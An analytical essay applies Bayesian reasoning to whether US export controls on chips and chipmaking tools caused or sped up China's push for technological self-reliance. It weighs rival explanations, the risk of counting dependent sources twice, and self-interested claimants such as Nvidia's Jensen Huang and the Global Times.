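We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how strongly each piece of evidence counts for or against each explanation, which Heuer's table leaves out. The likelihoods below are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

Each explanation starts with a probability of one third. Fairfield and Charman recommend this as one option because it doesn't favour any explanation in advance.

The first piece of evidence is that between 2018 and 2020, Chinese leaders began to describe dependence on foreign technology as a threat. We would expect this under B, so its likelihood is 0.8. Under A, the likelihood is 0.2, because plans dating from 2006 don't explain why the tone changed then, though it could have changed by chance or because a new five-year plan was due. Under C, the likelihood is also 0.2, because the change should have come after October 2022.

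The other piece of evidence is the toolmakers' research spending, which grew fast before 2022 and no faster afterwards. We would expect roughly this under A or B, but the AI boom might have made spending grow faster under either, so we give the evidence a probability of 0.6 under each. Under C we give it 0.2, because spending should have accelerated if the controls were the main cause, although the loss of foreign help could have hidden the effect.

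| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of the change in language | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the pattern in research spending | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The two likelihoods multiplied | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Final probability | 19% | 75% | 6% |

The final row divides each product by their sum, 0.64. Research spending doesn't distinguish A from B, so B's lead over A comes entirely from the language.

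The likelihood of 0.2 under A may therefore be too low, because officials may have used the sanctions as a pretext for spending they already wanted. If we raise it to 0.5, the products become 0.30, 0.48 and 0.04, and the final probabilities are about 37%, 59% and 5%. B is now 1.6 times as likely as A, down from 4 times.

An analyst who wants to be surer of B would therefore learn little from additional speeches from 2019, but more from what the same officials asked for before April 2018.

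The starting odds also matter. An analyst who agrees with FDD that Washington played no part in China's drive would not start by giving each explanation a one-third chance, and neither would someone who thinks the 2022 controls backfired.

| Starting probabilities (A, B, C) | Result if A's likelihood is 0.2 | Result if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 19%, 75%, 6% | 37%, 59%, 5% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 33%, 65%, 2% | 55%, 44%, 1% |
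| 10%, 30%, 60% | 7%, 80%, 13% | 15%, 73%, 12% |

With the lower likelihood, all three analysts end up favouring B. With the higher one, the analyst who initially favoured the earlier plans as the explanation still does. Two people who choose different likelihoods could argue for a long time about China when they really disagree about how readily Chinese officials use foreign pressure as an excuse.

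### What can go wrong with the numbers

Nobody measured the 0.2 or the 0.8. Fairfield and Charman concede that there is no clear procedure for turning documents and interviews into probabilities, and that numbers may only disguise vague language "with false precision". They prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit engineers use for sound. The decibel value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 10 decibels means ten times as probable and 30 means a thousand times. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive. In the worked example, all the evidence together favours B over C by about 11 decibels and B over A by 6, or by 2 if we take the pretext seriously.

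The method is also laborious. Fairfield and Charman's full analysis of six observations about Chile was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They recommend the method mostly for finding where scholars disagree. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) thinks the logic helps even people who don't use numbers.

Counting the same evidence twice is a worse error than a bad guess. Suppose an analyst reads two articles about the change in official language and treats them as separate evidence, although both rely on the same speeches. The analyst then uses the likelihoods of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 twice, and the probability of B rises from 75% to 92%. With three articles it reaches 98%. The analyst should instead estimate how probable the second article is under each explanation, given the first. If the second article only repeats the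 first, it is about equally probable under every explanation and does not change their probabilities.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice when studying China. Gregory Allen's CSIS paper on chipmaking equipment describes YMTC's campaign against American parts, but its source is Nikkei Asia, so both accounts rely on the same unnamed people.

Explanations can also be partly true together, while the sum assumes that exactly one is right. Fairfield and Charman's answer is to write the mixture down as an explanation of its own and start again. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to critics that they wrote with Bennett, defends this approach. Explanation D might be that the sanctions of 2018 to 2020 made the earlier plans urgent and the 2022 controls made them more urgent still. Let D have a likelihood of 0.8 for the language and 0.4 for the research spending. With four explanations at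 equal starting odds, and A's likelihood for the language back at 0.2, the results are:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 50% | 4% | 33% |

Adding D raises the probability that the 2022 controls contributed something (C plus D) from 6% to 37.5%. Part of that rise comes from the evidence and part from the list of explanations, since two of the four now involve the 2022 controls, compared with one of three before. Equal starting odds are therefore less neutral than they sound, because they depend on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities.

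Finally, the worked example treats China's push as a single thing, although the official language is evidence about aims and research spending is evidence about money. The language alone puts B at 67%, with A and C at 17% each. The spending alone leaves A and B tied at 43%, with C at 14%. Different explanations may well be right about different outcomes, and multiplying all the evidence together hides this.

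Journalists often report two outcomes in one sentence. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that the American rules of November 2026 will probably slow Chinese AI development and push firms towards Chinese chips. These outcomes are compatible because the first concerns results and the second activity, but a reader could quote either one alone as the effect of the controls. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner also co-wrote the CSIS article which argues that controls gave Chinese chipmakers new customers. These two conclusions are compatible for the same reason.

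### Claimants with something to gain

Most people who speak publicly about the controls have a stake in the answer. Chip sellers gain if Washington believes the controls backfire. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and that American firms were effectively shut out of it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), prepared for the Senate Banking Committee, he argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, an outcome that would also benefit Nvidia.

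The officials who wrote the controls gain if people think the controls work. The senior US official who told Allen that China's determination "was already an eleven" before October 2022 was in effect saying the controls had done no harm. American AI developers also gain if their Chinese competitors are short of chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment.

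Beijing gains from saying that pressure fails, since that might persuade Washington to stop applying it. *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who said further restrictions would not stop China and could prompt more innovation at home. Ten days later, experts in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said American pressure could speed up the shift to Chinese chips.

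Nvidia and the Global Times agree, but their agreement is weak evidence. Although their motives differ, both want fewer controls and would probably say this whether or not it were true.

Rhodium Group says Huang's camp, the American hawks and Beijing are each "discounting the costs of their preferred path". That doesn't make them all equally wrong. They are also among the best-informed people in the argument, because Nvidia sees its customers' orders and officials see intelligence reports, so ignoring everyone with an interest would exclude most of the people with relevant knowledge.

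Fairfield and Charman suggest a better way to handle such sources. The evidence is not that the controls backfired but that a particular person said so, and we should ask how probable that statement would be if it were true and if it were false. With invented numbers:

| Who says that the controls backfired | Probability of saying so if true | If false | Belief rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
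| A chip seller | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| An economist with no stake | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| An official who wrote the controls | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% |

The chip seller's claim is very weak evidence, because a chip seller would make it whether or not it was true. Officials rarely admit such things, so the official's statement is strong evidence. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Companies usually dislike announcing that they may grow more slowly, and these warnings also contradict Beijing's line that pressure fails. They are therefore better evidence that the controls hinder China than an American official's assurance would be.

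This discount applies only to claims that rest on the claimant's word. An argument or figure that others can check should be judged by whether it holds up. Huang argues that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, who don't sell chips, argue much the same. Some false statements by interested parties also carry penalties, so Nvidia's quarterly reports to American regulators deserve more trust than its chief executive's speeches.

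### A procedure, and a claim to try it on

An analyst who reads that a policy caused a rival's push, or will cause one, can take five steps:

1. Name the counterfactual: which policy, compared with what, and which outcome.
2. List the rival explanations, including mixed ones.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the evidence.
4. Check the predictions by several methods, and count sources that depend on each other once.
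5. Word the verdict with a verb (started, sped up, redirected or hindered) and a degree.

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang submitted a five-page statement to two House of Representatives committees that were looking into whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. The statement also argued against tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang said restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to grow. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he added.

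Huang is comparing tighter restrictions with licensed sales of chips like the H200, which Washington allowed for most of 2026. He is comparing their effects on how many AI chips Huawei sells in China and how good those chips become.

US export controls may be protecting Huawei's market, if Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips mainly because they can't get Nvidia's. Chinese regulators may be protecting it instead, if they would keep most of Nvidia's chips out even without those controls. Or protection may hardly matter for now, because Huawei already sells every chip its suppliers can make.

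If US export controls are protecting Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia, Nvidia's sales in China should have recovered once licences were available. If Beijing is protecting them, those sales should have stayed low. If manufacturing capacity is the limit, Huawei's sales should follow its suppliers' capacity whatever happens to Nvidia.

We already know how 2026 turned out, so it is too easy to write predictions that fit. The months after Nvidia stopped shipping in November are a fairer test. Huawei's sales should grow faster if US policy is protecting it from competition, and continue much as before if Chinese policy is protecting it or if manufacturing capacity limits its sales.

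Nvidia's own disclosures count against the first explanation. The company told investors that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July. It added in its quarterly report to regulators that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its licences covered. These disclosures are more credible because they fit poorly with the argument made by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

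Other evidence gives Huang's argument more support. Chinese companies' orders for Nvidia's workstation cards suggest that many would choose Nvidia if both governments let them, so shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei customers it would not otherwise have.

The 5G comparison is weaker. Huawei became a leader in 5G while it could still buy American parts, before Washington put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Its home market was protected, because China's state-owned phone companies bought most of their equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but American export controls had not created that protection.

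Tighter American controls would probably enlarge Huawei's protected market a little, but they did not create it, and in 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200 out of China. Whether Huawei's chips improve faster as a result depends largely on how many its suppliers can make. Heuer advises analysts to say in advance what would change their minds. This estimate of a small effect would be too low if Huawei's AI chip sales rose clearly during 2027, by much more than its suppliers' capacity, without any new Chinese restriction on Nvidia.
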